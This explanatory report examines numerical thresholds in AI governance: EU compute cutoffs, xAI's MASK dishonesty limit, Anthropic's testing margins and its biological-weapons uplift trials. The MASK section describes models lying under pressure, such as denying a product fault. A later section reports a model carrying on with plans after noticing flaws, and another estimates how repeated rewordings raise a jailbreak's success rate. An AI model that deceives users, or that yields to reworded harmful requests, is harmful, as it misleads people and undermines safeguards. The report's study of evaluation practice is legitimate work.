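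The last difficulty arises when one company modifies another's model. Under the guidelines, the modifying company generally becomes responsible for the result only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. If it cannot find out or estimate that figure, the threshold is a third of the relevant cutoff, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 for a model with systemic risk. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications are currently this large. But much smaller ones can matter. Erben and colleagues cite a small model whose score on a set of school mathematics problems rose from 45% to 68% after extra training that used about 2% of the original compute.

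The one-third rule also makes the legal effect of the same training depend on who does it. If the original developer adds 20% to the example model's training compute, the total crosses the European threshold, but neither company has to notify anyone if a customer does that training independently.

| Version of the example model | Count under the Commission's guidelines | Side of the 10^25 line |
|---|---|---|
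| Pre-training only | 9.0 × 10^24 | Below |
| With 20% later training by the developer | 1.08 × 10^25 | Above |
| With 20% later training by another company | 9.0 × 10^24 | Below |
| With private synthetic data | 1.1 × 10^25 | Above |
| With the same synthetic data made public | 9.0 × 10^24 | Below |

The Commission's AI Office has since published an FAQ on thresholds and modified models. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* summarises it and adds that companies still find many of the technical distinctions hard to interpret. The Office has relied mainly on technical discussions with companies and expects to use its formal powers when discussions are not enough.

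### How much of the uncertainty can better accounting remove?

The guidelines let developers use any method whose result they believe to be accurate within 30%. If a developer reports 9 × 10^24, the true figure could be anywhere from 6.3 × 10^24 to 1.17 × 10^25. Any estimate between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25 could therefore be on the wrong side of the 10^25 cutoff. Even so, a developer must notify the Commission if its estimate is above the cutoff, and must keep monitoring its use of compute if the estimate is below. This is the simplest decision rule in metrology, with a cap on the error but no guard band (a margin around the cutoff that allows for error). The guidelines also require notifications to give the estimate to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25, although the second figure means very little with a 30% margin of error.

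To protect the public from undercounting, the Commission could require developers to notify it at 7.7 × 10^24 FLOP. This would burden developers little if notification were the only consequence, but a developer that crosses the threshold takes on all the duties at once.

The choice of method also gives developers some room to pick a favourable figure, as banks could with their risk models. Erben and colleagues compared hardware counts with parameter counts for 23 estimates and found that the two differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. If the two methods gave 9 × 10^24 and 1.26 × 10^25 for the same model, a developer free to choose could report the first and stay below a cutoff of 10^25. Erben and colleagues propose requiring both figures and using their geometric mean, which here is √(9 × 12.6) × 10^24, or about 1.06 × 10^25. A large gap between the two would also alert the regulator to a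 possible mistake.

One of their proposals would make the count less strict by letting developers leave out minor activities that together make up less than 20% of the total, unless the regulator asked about them. The later training in the example is 17% of the total, so leaving it out could put the model back below the cutoff.

Heim and Koessler give a simpler reason not to worry much about the details, which is that training compute for leading models has been growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, a 20% difference in the count equals about seven weeks of growth, and a factor of 1.4 equals about three months. A developer who counts in its own favor to stay just under the threshold will probably cross it with its next large model. The count is therefore accurate enough for a filter, provided the rules specify what to include, but it would be a poor basis for fining a company whose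 estimate was 9.5 × 10^24 when an inspector's was 10^25.

### Compute and danger can drift apart

Even if compute were counted perfectly, increasingly capable models would fall below a fixed cutoff as algorithms improve. If the compute needed for a dangerous ability halved every year, a developer who needed 10^25 operations today would need only 1.25 × 10^24 in three years. The real rate is uncertain because experiments at the largest scale are too expensive to run.

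Erben and colleagues concluded in 2025 that the link between pre-training compute and capability had weakened. One cause was the growth of later training, which can improve a model out of proportion to the compute it uses. Heim and Koessler had already cited estimates that such improvements could match the effect of increasing training compute 5 to 20 times. Another cause was that models such as OpenAI's o1 use more compute when answering users. The example model needs about 2 × 10^14 operations to write an answer of 1,000 tokens. If it instead writes 100 solutions of 10,000 tokens each and picks the best, it uses 1,000 times as many. It may then solve problems it would otherwise fail, but its training compute count stays the same.

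Small models can also be strong at narrow tasks. Gupta and colleagues compared two models that identify objects in images. The one with 170 million parameters scored 81.7 out of 100 on a standard test, while the one with 3 billion scored 73.4. This is weak evidence about the dangers the laws mainly address, since a specialised image model can't plan a cyberattack, but it shows that a cutoff for general-purpose models will miss some specialised ones.

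Compute remains useful despite these problems. Erben and colleagues thought compute thresholds would fail entirely if developers stopped increasing training compute and relied instead on later improvements that need little compute, but they found no sign of this. They still considered compute the best measure available before release.

Critics often call the European cutoff outdated, but they can mean either that it is too high or that it is too low. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the cutoff if its purpose is to catch every model with a certain dangerous ability. A cutoff meant to catch only the most advanced models has to rise as leading developers use more compute. The AI Act's definition of high-impact capabilities fits this second purpose, and the Commission has confirmed that the required level will change over time. Erben and colleagues therefore recommended raising the cutoff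 to 10^26. That would leave out older models whose abilities have become ordinary, but it would also miss any newer model that is dangerous despite using less compute. The Commission would have to find and designate these newer models one by one.

### How many models do the cutoffs cover?

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how quickly the number of covered models will grow. It projects total spending on AI compute, estimates the share that will go to training released models, and divides that share among models of different sizes according to the pattern from 2017 to 2023.

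| Cutoff | Publicly available models, April 2025 | Median forecast for the end of 2028 | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | About 30 | 165 | 103–306 |
| 10^26 | 2 | 81 | 45–148 |

The legal number may differ because some of these models will never be sold in Europe, while companies that modify models could add to the total. Kumar and Manning warn that their database includes only notable models, so the medians are probably somewhat low.

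Developers seldom publish their training compute, so the forecast is hard to check against events. If the 2025 figures grew at a steady percentage rate, about 65 models would be above 10^25 in December 2026 and about 11 above 10^26. In April 2026, Bertuzzi wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were expected to pass 10^25 in the coming months. If that meant tens of additional models, growth was faster than the median forecast, but the statement is too vague to be sure. Erben and colleagues' forecasts for dates up to August 2026 ranged from 25 models to 2,007, so even a large error would have been hard to recognise.

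The growth matters because the regulator has limited staff. The independent experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter in the EU's code of practice assumed that it would apply to only 5 to 15 companies. In a statement in *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Future of Life Institute's online edition of the text, they warned that the cutoff might cover hundreds of models within a few years and urged the Commission to use its power to change the cutoff. Bertuzzi reported that several EU governments had also asked for an update but that the Commission had not committed to one.

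A relative cutoff would keep the number of models covered steadier. Kumar and Manning estimate that 14 to 16 models a year will use at least a tenth as much compute as the largest training run so far. Erben and colleagues suggest a similar cutoff to examine the 10 to 20 most advanced models. But a developer can comply with a relative cutoff only if it knows the size of the largest run, which may be a competitor's secret. It could also plan a model above the cutoff and find that the cutoff has risen past it by the time of release.

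### Limits in proposed international agreements

Some researchers and campaigners want countries to agree not to train models with more than a certain amount of compute. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements or ways to verify them, four of which include a compute limit. Scher and colleagues would prohibit training above 10^24 operations, and Al Ramiah and colleagues above 10^25. The other two proposals, one by Aguirre and one by Miotti and colleagues, set the limit at 10^27, a thousand times the strictest. Scher and colleagues would also start monitoring at 10^22, while the two proposals with the 10^27 limit would require licences from 10^25, the level at which the EU requires notification.

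Counting errors would have more serious consequences under a ban. The example model's pre-training alone would stay below Al Ramiah and colleagues' limit, but its later training would push the total over, so the developer could legally finish the model only if the later training didn't count.

A low limit covers more potential dangers but is harder to enforce. At 40% utilisation, about 300 H100 chips could perform 10^24 operations in 100 days, while 10^27 would take about 290,000. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can usually find sites with 10,000 or more such chips if nobody is hiding them. At 1,000 chips, the cooling equipment looks like that of a hospital or hotel, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. As algorithms improve, governments would have to lower the limit to keep covering the same abilities, and inspectors would have to look for ever smaller sites.

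## What happened to the test scores, safety margins and testing intervals in company policies?

Most company policies depend on test results rather than on compute cutoffs, which can apply before anyone has tested the model. A few name a particular test and the score that requires action. Early policies also specified how often to test, or how far below the danger level a model had to be. Companies have since dropped or loosened most of these numbers.

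### xAI's limit on dishonest answers

In August 2025, xAI, which makes the Grok models, published a risk management framework with two numerical conditions for releasing a model (xAI, 2025). The model had to be dishonest less than half the time on a benchmark called MASK, and it had to answer fewer than one in 20 "restricted" questions about biology and chemistry.

MASK tests whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. According to *A Benchmark for Measuring Honesty in AI Systems*, it focuses on situations such as professional communication, reporting statistics and requests for disinformation. The public version has about 1,000 scenarios. Testers record what the model says when it has a reason to lie, then ask about the same fact in a separate, neutral setting and compare the answers. For example, a model playing a company's press officer might deny a product fault that it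 acknowledges when asked plainly. The dishonesty rate is the share of questions on which the model has a consistent belief and explicitly contradicts it.

Under this definition, a model that dodges the question has not lied, and a trivial lie counts as much as a dangerous one. xAI used the score to judge the risk of people losing control of an AI system. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* objects that MASK has "almost nothing to do with" catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system causes disaster by pursuing goals its developers did not intend. The objection is persuasive because a model can score badly on MASK just by doing what it is told. xAI's explanations of its own results support this. It attributed one model's high rate partly to training it to answer any request that showed no clear criminal intent, and said a later model's low rate may have come from better instruction-following.

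On 26 August, six days after the date on the framework, xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) gave a dishonesty rate of 71.9% for a new coding model, the first to exceed the limit. xAI released the model anyway. The company did not mention the limit and wrote that the result raised no serious concerns because it did not expect people to use the model widely as a general assistant, although it noted that they could.

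xAI could argue that it had kept to its framework, which allowed for cases where the benefits of a release "may outweigh the risks identified by a particular benchmark". But with that exception, a score above 50% did not oblige the company to do anything.

The table shows the MASK results for Grok models up to April 2026. The Grok 4 Fast results come from *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning*, a page in Microsoft's catalogue of AI models, and the Grok 4.1 results come from The Decoder's *Grok 4.1 tops emotional intelligence scores yet drifts into sycophancy*.

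| Model | Dishonesty rate | Under the 50% limit? |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 43% | Yes |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 71.9% | No |
| Grok 4 Fast, with reasoning | 47% | Yes |
| Grok 4 Fast, without reasoning | 63% | No |
| Grok 4.1, with reasoning | 49% | Yes |
| Grok 4.1, without reasoning | 46% | Yes |
| Grok 4.20, single agent | 27% (modified test) | Yes |
| Grok 4.20, several agents | Not tested | Unknown |

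Grok 4.1 passed by one percentage point. A model with a true rate of 49% will score 50% or more about 27% of the time on 1,000 randomly drawn questions. xAI had no guard band to allow for this.

The framework also did not specify how to run the test, which can affect the result. Turning off reasoning put Grok 4 Fast over the limit, and *The MASK Benchmark* reports that telling models always to be honest improved their honesty by about 12%. For Grok 4.20, xAI used a "modified version" of MASK without explaining the modification (*Grok 4.20 System Card*, 2026). It gave no score for the mode in which several copies of the model work together, because MASK replaces the instructions that those copies need. xAI therefore released this mode without a score to compare with the limit that applied to it.

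By then xAI (2025) had repeated both limits unchanged in a revision dated 30 December. xAI (2026) dropped them from the rules for accepting risk that it adopted on 30 June 2026. Under these rules the company considers "risk tiers" and "appropriate safety margins", for which it gives no figures, and makes an "overall judgment based on all the available evidence".

xAI still runs a version of the test. Both xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) and xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) list one called "MASK-Rectified". The company corrected Grok 4.6's MASK result five days after first publishing the card. An error like that could have changed whether a model near the old limit was fit for release.

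### Restricted questions and coding problems

The second limit is more closely tied to a recognisable danger. xAI wrote the restricted questions with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and kept them private. This stops other developers from training on them but also stops outsiders from checking the result. The framework did not specify whether testers should ask the questions plainly or try to trick the model.

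That choice matters because attackers can try again. Suppose a model answers 5% of restricted requests, and each rewording has an independent 5% chance of success. Someone who tries 20 wordings will get an answer with probability 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. Real attempts are not independent. A model may refuse one topic every time and another hardly ever, so the true figure could be much lower or higher. An average over questions also doesn't show whether the few answers that got through were harmless or the ones an attacker most needed.

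xAI's published results are hard to compare with the limit. For xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), the company measured how often its input filter, a separate program that screens requests, refused prompts seeking restricted chemical and biological knowledge. For Grok 4.20, xAI wrote only that the filter refused "almost all direct requests" of this kind, which could mean 96% or 99.9%. Two weeks after dropping the limit, xAI reported that Grok 4.5 was 96.7% to 97.9% accurate at refusing requests about weapons of mass destruction. If that is the share of harmful requests it refused, the model would probably have met the old standard, but xAI did not present it as a result on the original questions.

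Magic, a start-up that develops coding models, decided to begin more serious testing when its models reached 50% on LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems. METR's survey quotes Magic's commitment to develop detailed tests for dangerous abilities before deploying frontier coding models. Magic's policy covers cyberattacks, automated AI research, models that copy themselves and biological weapons.

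A contest problem doesn't measure any of these directly. It has a short, clear statement and an answer that a computer can check, while someone breaking into a network has to work out what the problem is. Programming skill is still a plausible early sign of the first three dangers, and a false alarm would only lead Magic to do some extra testing. The score is a worse indicator of the danger from biological weapons, because a model could know a great deal of virology and be mediocre at programming.

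The 50% figure also has no fixed meaning. LiveCodeBench adds new problems over time so that models cannot rely on memorised answers. If the new problems are harder, the same model will score lower. A trigger would need to specify which problems count and how many attempts the model gets at each one. A model with a 30% chance of solving each problem on any one attempt would solve about 66% (1 − 0.7³) if it got three independent attempts and testers counted the best.

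### Effective compute

Companies also had to decide when to test again. Results can become outdated as training continues, but thorough tests take weeks. Three companies tied their schedules to growth in effective compute, which adjusts training compute for improvements in algorithms. OpenAI's early policy called for new tests after a twofold increase, Anthropic's after a fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's after a sixfold increase. Over a 64-fold increase, OpenAI would test six times, Anthropic three times and Google DeepMind twice.

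This comparison assumes that all three companies measured effective compute in the same way, but there was no standard method. The second version of Anthropic's policy, from October 2024, measures growth in effective compute against an older model, by estimating how much more compute that model's original training method would have needed to match the new model's performance. If it would have needed four times as much, effective compute has grown fourfold, even if the developer only doubled the number of operations and the remaining gain came from better algorithms.

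To apply the definition, a company has to choose which tests to use and how much weight to give each. Suppose a new model performs as well on coding tests as the old method would have with 5 times the compute, and as well on science tests as it would have with 3 times. If the two subjects count equally, a weighted geometric mean gives

5^0.5 × 3^0.5 ≈ 3.9,

so the company need not retest under a fourfold rule. If coding counts for 60%, the result is

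5^0.6 × 3^0.4 ≈ 4.1,

and it must. Neither weighting is wrong. The inputs are also uncertain, because a company rarely spends the money to train an outdated method at five times the scale. It has to extend a trend from smaller models.

A count of operations at least has the same unit everywhere, but an increase in effective compute depends on each company's baseline and choice of tests, so an outsider cannot convert one company's figure into another's. Anthropic acknowledged that how to track effective compute was "an open research question" and that it might adopt a different metric.

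The policy also had no way to include improvements made after the initial training, such as better prompts and tools, so it required new tests after six months' worth had accumulated. That interval is easy to check but is a crude measure of progress, since a team might make none in six months or a great deal in one month.

All three companies have dropped their multiples. OpenAI and Google DeepMind replaced theirs with more general wording when they revised their frameworks in 2025. Anthropic kept its fourfold rule in 2024 but has since removed it, and its July 2026 policy requires risk reports at calendar intervals instead. Testing schedules are still common, though, and nine of the twelve policies in METR's survey contained some commitment on when or how often to test.

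### Anthropic's sixfold margin

Anthropic's first policy also required the company to test at least every three months, use 1% of compute for elicitation, and keep a sixfold margin of effective compute between the tested model and the danger level.

The margin was meant to give Anthropic time to react. The company retested after every fourfold increase in effective compute, so even just before a retest, a sixfold margin would leave a factor of 1.5 for mistakes and unexpected improvements.

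A sixfold margin would last only until effective compute had grown sixfold. In 2024 Anthropic estimated that the compute used to train leading models had been growing 4.2-fold a year and that better algorithms were worth a further 2.8-fold, or about 12-fold together. At that rate the margin would last about nine months. Anthropic also informally estimated that improvements after initial training were worth another threefold a year, which would shorten the margin to six months.

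Checking whether a model has the required margin is harder than calculating how long that margin would last. Suppose a model scores 30% on a set of dangerous tasks, and experts judge that it would become dangerous at 60%. If scores rise by 10 points each time effective compute doubles, the model is three doublings away from danger, which is an eightfold margin, and the company passes. If scores rise by 15 points per doubling, the model is only two doublings away, which is a fourfold margin, and the company fails.

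Past models can suggest how fast scores will rise, but the next model may not follow the trend. The 60% is also a judgement, and lowering it to 50% would cut the eightfold margin to fourfold. Unlike a laboratory setting a guard band, Anthropic had no measured error to derive the number six from.

The 1% rule was easier to check but less informative. For a model trained with 10^25 operations, it would require 10^23 operations for elicitation, which an auditor with access to the company's records could add up. But the amount of compute doesn't measure how well the elicitation worked. A team could use the full 1% on a method that barely improved the model's score and neglect a simple prompt change that would have improved it a great deal.

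### The 2024 compliance review

After about a year, Anthropic reviewed how well it had followed the policy and published four shortfalls:

- It completed its most recent tests three days after the three-month deadline.
- It replaced the tasks named in the policy for testing autonomy without updating the policy, which arguably required an update.
- Some tests lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or choosing the best of several answers.
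- In one domain, nobody had explicitly designed the tests to establish the sixfold margin.

Anthropic judged that each of these posed minimal risk. The three extra days, it wrote, had allowed its teams to improve the tests.

The first and last findings show that people can check some numbers but not others. The company knew exactly how late it was, even though it considered the policy's definition of the interval ambiguous. In a draft dated 20 February 2025, xAI (2025) set a deadline that was just as easy to check. It planned to publish an updated framework within three months, and the version with its two numerical limits is dated 20 August.

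Anthropic could not say whether its safety margin had been fivefold or tenfold. It wrote that existing techniques could not give "confident buffer predictions", so it had relied on observations and rough predictions. It considered this acceptable because abilities were improving fairly smoothly as models grew, but warned that quantitative predictions might become necessary later. If Anthropic was right about the smooth improvement, the model was probably well short of the danger level. That is a reasonable argument that the model was safe, but it does not show that the margin was sixfold.

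In October 2024 Anthropic replaced most of these figures.

| Subject | First policy (2023) | Finding of the review | Second policy (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum interval between tests | 3 months | 3 days late | 6 months of accumulated improvements |
| Distance from danger | Sixfold margin | Tests in one domain not designed to show it | A case that the model is far enough below the threshold, plus informal forecasts |
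| Elicitation | 1% of compute | Basic techniques missing from some tests | Match the effort expected of realistic attackers |

### Was the change an improvement?

Anthropic gave different reasons for different changes. It said the three-month interval had led teams to test often rather than thoroughly. This is an ordinary trade-off, and the company replaced the interval with another checkable number. It dropped the sixfold margin because the science of testing was "not currently mature enough" to support confident predictions about the right size, though it still hoped to have such a margin one day. It also stopped fixing tests in advance, arguing that predefined tests might miss new risks or raise the alarm too early, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for its board to approve each one.

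The new elicitation rule was better than the old one because a fixed share of compute is a poor measure of whether an attacker could get more out of the model than the testers did. But the term "realistic attackers" leaves much to interpretation. A tester who imagines a lone amateur will stop testing much sooner than one who imagines a criminal group with programmers and a budget.

The second policy also required Anthropic to treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless the company could show that the model was far enough below it. This could be more cautious than a fixed margin, because uncertainty counted against release. But the chief executive and the official in charge of the policy decided whether the evidence was sufficient.

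Critics saw that as a serious weakness. One complained that the "if" in Anthropic's if-then commitments had come to depend on the judgement of executives with strong commercial reasons to approve a release. Another reader answered that the first policy had not fully specified its tests either, and that the executives could only accept or reject a case their staff had made. The critic conceded both points but still saw a loss, because the first policy had at least aimed for definite triggers, such as a model passing half of a set of tasks designed to test its autonomy.

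The critic is more convincing about the autonomy tasks than about the safety margin. Someone with the tasks and the model could count how many the model passed, so Anthropic gave up a real check when it stopped naming a score, even if the tasks needed replacing. It gave up less by dropping the sixfold safety margin, because nobody had been able to tell whether a model met it. Still, because the policy contained that figure, Anthropic had to ask whether its tests could establish a margin, and to admit that in one domain they had not been designed to.

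A margin defined by test results would have been easier to check. Anthropic could have named a set of tasks noticeably easier than the dangerous ones and promised stronger safeguards once a model passed half of them. The results would not have shown how much more compute the model needed to become dangerous, and the company would have had to replace the tasks as it learned more. But readers could have seen when the company replaced the tasks and whether the new ones were harder.

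In the 2024 policy, Anthropic added a commitment to have a third party review, about once a year, whether it had followed its main procedures. The review covered only "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so the reviewer could report that a test was three days late but had no mandate to decide whether a model was far enough from danger.

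## How did companies decide whether a model had crossed a biological-weapons threshold?

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards against helping people build biological weapons, even though a trial result was below the company's cutoff. People who used the model had scored 2.53 times as high as people without it, and the cutoff was 2.8. Two months later OpenAI also applied stronger safeguards to one of its products without having shown that the product had crossed the threshold.

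### The wording of the thresholds

Anthropic's threshold for known weapons covers models that can "significantly help" people with a basic technical background make or obtain, and use, chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. OpenAI's 2025 framework sets its threshold at "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to such novices, meaning help they could not get otherwise. Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework covers models that could "significantly assist" an attacker with few resources, causing a "substantial increase" in the attacker's ability to kill large numbers of people.

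The decision depends on the words "significantly", "meaningful" and "substantial", and none of the three companies attached a number to them. A model might help an attacker a little, by saving an afternoon of reading, or a great deal, by turning near-certain failure into likely success. Testers have to draw a line somewhere between these extremes by choosing a task, a way of scoring it and a cutoff, and the exact numbers come from these choices.

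### How an uplift trial works

Because quiz scores are a weak guide to practical help, Anthropic also compared its models with the most easily accessible alternative, the internet. In an uplift trial, testers recruit two groups with similar backgrounds and give both the same task and time limit. One group may use only the internet. The other also gets the model, usually with its safeguards removed so that refusals do not hide what it can do. Graders then score everyone's work, and the testers calculate

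uplift = average score with the model / average score without it.

The task can be writing a plan or doing laboratory work. Written plans are quicker to test, but they don't show hands-on skill, and experts disagree about how much of an obstacle the lack of that skill is.

In Anthropic's trial of Opus 4, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) lists this trial but none for the six other companies it covers, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

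Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) gives average scores of 25% for the internet-only group and 63%, plus or minus 13 points, for the group with Opus 4. The group with Sonnet 4, a weaker model released at the same time, averaged 42%, plus or minus 11 points, an uplift of 1.70x over the internet-only group.

With the internet-only group at 25%, the Opus 4 group would have needed an average of 70% for an uplift of 2.8. That is 7 points above its actual average of 63%, well within the margin of 13 points. *Claude 4*, an online summary of the model's test results, gives the same margin for the internet-only group, so that group's score could reasonably have been anywhere from 12% to 38%. If the Opus 4 group's score stays at 63%, the uplift is 5.3 with an internet-only score of 12% and 1.7 with a score of 38%. An internet-only score of 22.5% would have raised the uplift to 2.8. The trial had about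 ten people in each group, too few to justify reporting the uplift to two decimal places and hardly enough to justify one.

### Ratios and low baselines

The same uplift can also mean quite different things depending on how well people do without the model.

| Internet-only score | Score needed for an uplift of 2.8 | Highest possible uplift |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5.6% | 50 |
| 10% | 28% | 10 |
| 25% (Opus 4 trial) | 70% | 4 |
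| 40% | Impossible (112%) | 2.5 |

A cutoff of 2.8 means little unless the reader knows the task and the kind of people who took part. If the task is so hard that the internet-only group scores 2%, a model can cross the cutoff when its users score only 5.6%. If that group scores 40% on an easier task, even a model that produces perfect plans stays below the cutoff, because 100% is only 2.5 times 40%.

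Ratios are also unstable when the baseline is close to zero. Suppose nine of the ten people without the model score nothing and the tenth scores 20%, for an average of 2%. If the group with the model averages 6%, the uplift is 3. If that tenth person had scored 10% instead, the uplift would be 6, even though the group with the model had scored the same.

A score on a written plan doesn't measure the probability of success. Every participant in the Opus 4 trial made at least one critical error. Suppose a project has five steps, all of which must work. Someone with a 50% chance at each step will complete the project about 3% of the time (0.5^5), and someone with an 80% chance will complete it about 33% of the time. A 1.6-fold uplift on each step therefore becomes a more than 10-fold uplift on the whole project. But if nobody in the group can do one of the steps and the model doesn't help with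 it, the uplift on the other four makes no difference. A 2.53-fold uplift in rubric points could therefore correspond to a much larger or much smaller change in the danger.

### Safeguards without a verdict

Under Anthropic's 2024 policy, uncertainty about whether a model had crossed the threshold counted against release, so the company could act without settling the question. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) applied that rule to Opus 4. The stronger safeguards, which the company called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), included better protection against theft of the model and filters that block dangerous questions and answers. According to the report, Anthropic had started preparing them for future models, although its previous model did not need them.

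The trial was only part of the evidence. Deloitte staff with biosecurity experience spent three days questioning Opus 4 and found substantially more risk in some parts of acquiring a weapon, along with errors that would have stopped many attackers. Anthropic concluded that it could no longer rule out the need for the safeguards, and it regarded an uplift of 2.53 as "sufficiently close" to 2.8, according to *Claude 4*. It was willing to release Sonnet 4, which had an uplift of 1.70, under ordinary protections. Anthropic's threshold for acting therefore lay somewhere between 1.70 and 2.53, which amounts to a guard band whose width the company had not fixed.

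In July 2025, OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent as "High" capability in biology and chemistry and turned on the safeguards required at that level. ChatGPT Agent was a version of the company's chatbot that could browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. OpenAI said it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, and described the decision as precautionary.

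Anthropic then made the precaution routine by requiring ASL-3 for every model whose general abilities, as compared by automated tests, were similar to or greater than those of Opus 4. It reserved the expensive trials used for this threshold for weaker models, which might qualify for lighter protection. This was a sensible use of money for choosing safeguards, but it meant that Anthropic no longer ran the Opus 4 trial on its strongest models, which the public had most reason to want tested.

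### The "zone of ambiguity"

By February 2026 Anthropic was still unsure whether its models had crossed the threshold for known weapons, a situation it described as a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the tests that it could run quickly and easily, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing those tests wasn't strong evidence that the risk was high. The company had also supported an extensive laboratory trial. Those results were ambiguous too, partly because such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. For example, a six-month study that began in April 2026 with Anthropic's best model would have ended four months after that model's successor appeared in June.

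That April model was Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic offered only to selected partners because of its skill at hacking. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes a harder uplift trial, in which biologists with PhDs but no weapons experience had 16 hours to write a complete laboratory protocol. Six used only the internet, ten also had the older model Opus 4.6, and twelve had Mythos Preview. Graders looked for 18 critical failures, any one of which would ruin the procedure. Anthropic had decided to treat the result as notable if the Mythos Preview group averaged fewer than 1.8 critical failures.

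The group with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures per protocol, and the group with Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6. The best protocol had two critical failures, and only two people's protocols had fewer than four. In five further runs, the model worked alone and averaged 4.0, about the same as the people who used it. Anthropic didn't state an uplift ratio because this cutoff was based on the number of failures. Counting failures avoids the problem of low baselines, but the cutoff no longer measures how much the model adds to what people could already do.

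The result was well short of the cutoff, but differences between models in this trial should be treated with some caution. In an earlier round, people with Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 failures, fewer than people with its successor, Opus 4.6. The Opus 4.5 group may have done better because they had four days instead of three to use their 16 hours, or the difference may have been chance.

Other tests of the same model pointed the other way:

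| Test of Mythos Preview | Level Anthropic considered notable | Result | Reached? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols written by biologists with the model | Fewer than 1.8 critical failures | 4.3 | No |
| Experts' ratings of uplift, from 0 to 4 | Median of 2 | 2 | Yes |
| Two long virology tasks | Above 0.80 | 0.81 and 0.94 | Yes |
| Virology questions with images | 0.221, the experts' average | 0.574 | Yes |

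All four were meant to provide evidence about known weapons, and Anthropic had no formula for combining them. The company wrote that it was hard to be confident whether the model had crossed the threshold, and it kept the safeguards on.

Anthropic also moved the protocol trial from one threshold to another. In February, it had listed the Opus 4.5 round as evidence about novel weapons, a higher threshold, and had used the same figure of 1.8 to rule out danger. In April, it listed the trial under known weapons. This may well have been an improvement, since the task involved a published procedure. But if 1.8 could be used for both thresholds, it cannot have been derived very closely from either.

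One of the virology tasks shows how little a narrow pass can mean. Mythos Preview scored 0.81, just above the cutoff of 0.80, and its successor, Mythos 5, scored 0.77. Mythos 5 wrote shorter answers and often skipped small steps that earned points under the rubric, and Anthropic did not think it was worse at the underlying work.

### A new threshold for novel weapons

Until May 2026, Anthropic's higher threshold covered models able to "significantly help" attackers, such as moderately funded teams with expert support, to develop and use weapons that do not exist yet and could do damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19. In April the company admitted that, on a "very literal reading", Mythos Preview and many other models already gave significant help, because they made such teams more productive in general. Anthropic had meant help more like constant access to a world-leading expert, and it said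 it would probably revise the wording.

Anthropic revised its biological-weapons threshold on 26 May. The new threshold covers models that can "functionally substitute" for the scarce human expertise that is now the main barrier to developing such weapons. A well-resourced team would have to be able to use the model at every stage, from designing a weapon to using it, instead of recruiting one of a small number of leading specialists. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) justifies the revision by saying it would "better track the threat model of concern".

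The revision raised the amount of help required, from significant help to replacing a top specialist, but lowered the amount of damage required, from far beyond COVID-19 to "comparable to or worse than" COVID-19.

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi criticised the first of these changes. He thought replacing scarce experts was a reasonable main scenario but worried about considering only that one. He also argued that companies should honour a threshold even when they think a crossing should not count, because "that is what commitments are for". The bar for loosening a rule, he added, should be much higher when the change is a response to a pending event. He thought companies would change or ignore a threshold if a harmless model technically crossed it, but would also act on an obviously dangerous model that had not crossed one.

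Anthropic's assessment of Mythos 5 in June suggests that the narrower wording mattered. Anthropic concluded that the model could probably speed up well-resourced expert teams working on novel weapons and "materially increase their chances of success". That sounds like significant help under the old wording, provided the weapons were destructive enough, but it did not count under the new wording because the model could not replace most kinds of world-class expert.

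There is still a fair case for the revision. A threshold that, read literally, many existing models have already crossed does not help a company decide when to take further precautions. Anthropic had also announced the problem in April, before it published its verdict on Mythos 5. It then gave the general-access version of the model extra biology safeguards even though it had judged that the model had not crossed the threshold, so it did not use the new wording to avoid precautions.

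### Assessing the models of late 2026

Anthropic placed Mythos 5 "near the border" of the new threshold. Its strongest evidence that the model might have crossed it came from an exercise on defending a crop against an engineered disease. Six teams each paired a biologist with someone skilled at using language models. Three of the biologists specialized in plant disease and three did not. Two of the three teams without a specialist beat all three specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility, and in 16 hours they produced plans that graders thought would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

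This suggests that the model made up for missing expertise, which is what the new threshold concerns. But all six teams had the model, so the exercise did not measure how large the specialists' advantage would have been without it. With three teams on each side, one unusually good or bad pairing could also have changed the order.

However, expert testers found that Mythos 5 rarely produced ideas they considered new, and that it tended to carry out plans even after noticing flaws in them. Anthropic could not test the model's designs in a laboratory before release. It weighed all the evidence and decided that the model had not crossed the threshold, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment" than for earlier models.

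Later decisions relied partly on this one. Anthropic judged that Opus 5 posed no more chemical or biological risk than Mythos 5, and gave it the same protections as an earlier Opus model. It decided that Fable 5.1, a general-access model released after August, had also not crossed the novel-weapons threshold. Anthropic made that judgement "with some uncertainty" and kept the biological safeguards it had used for Fable 5.

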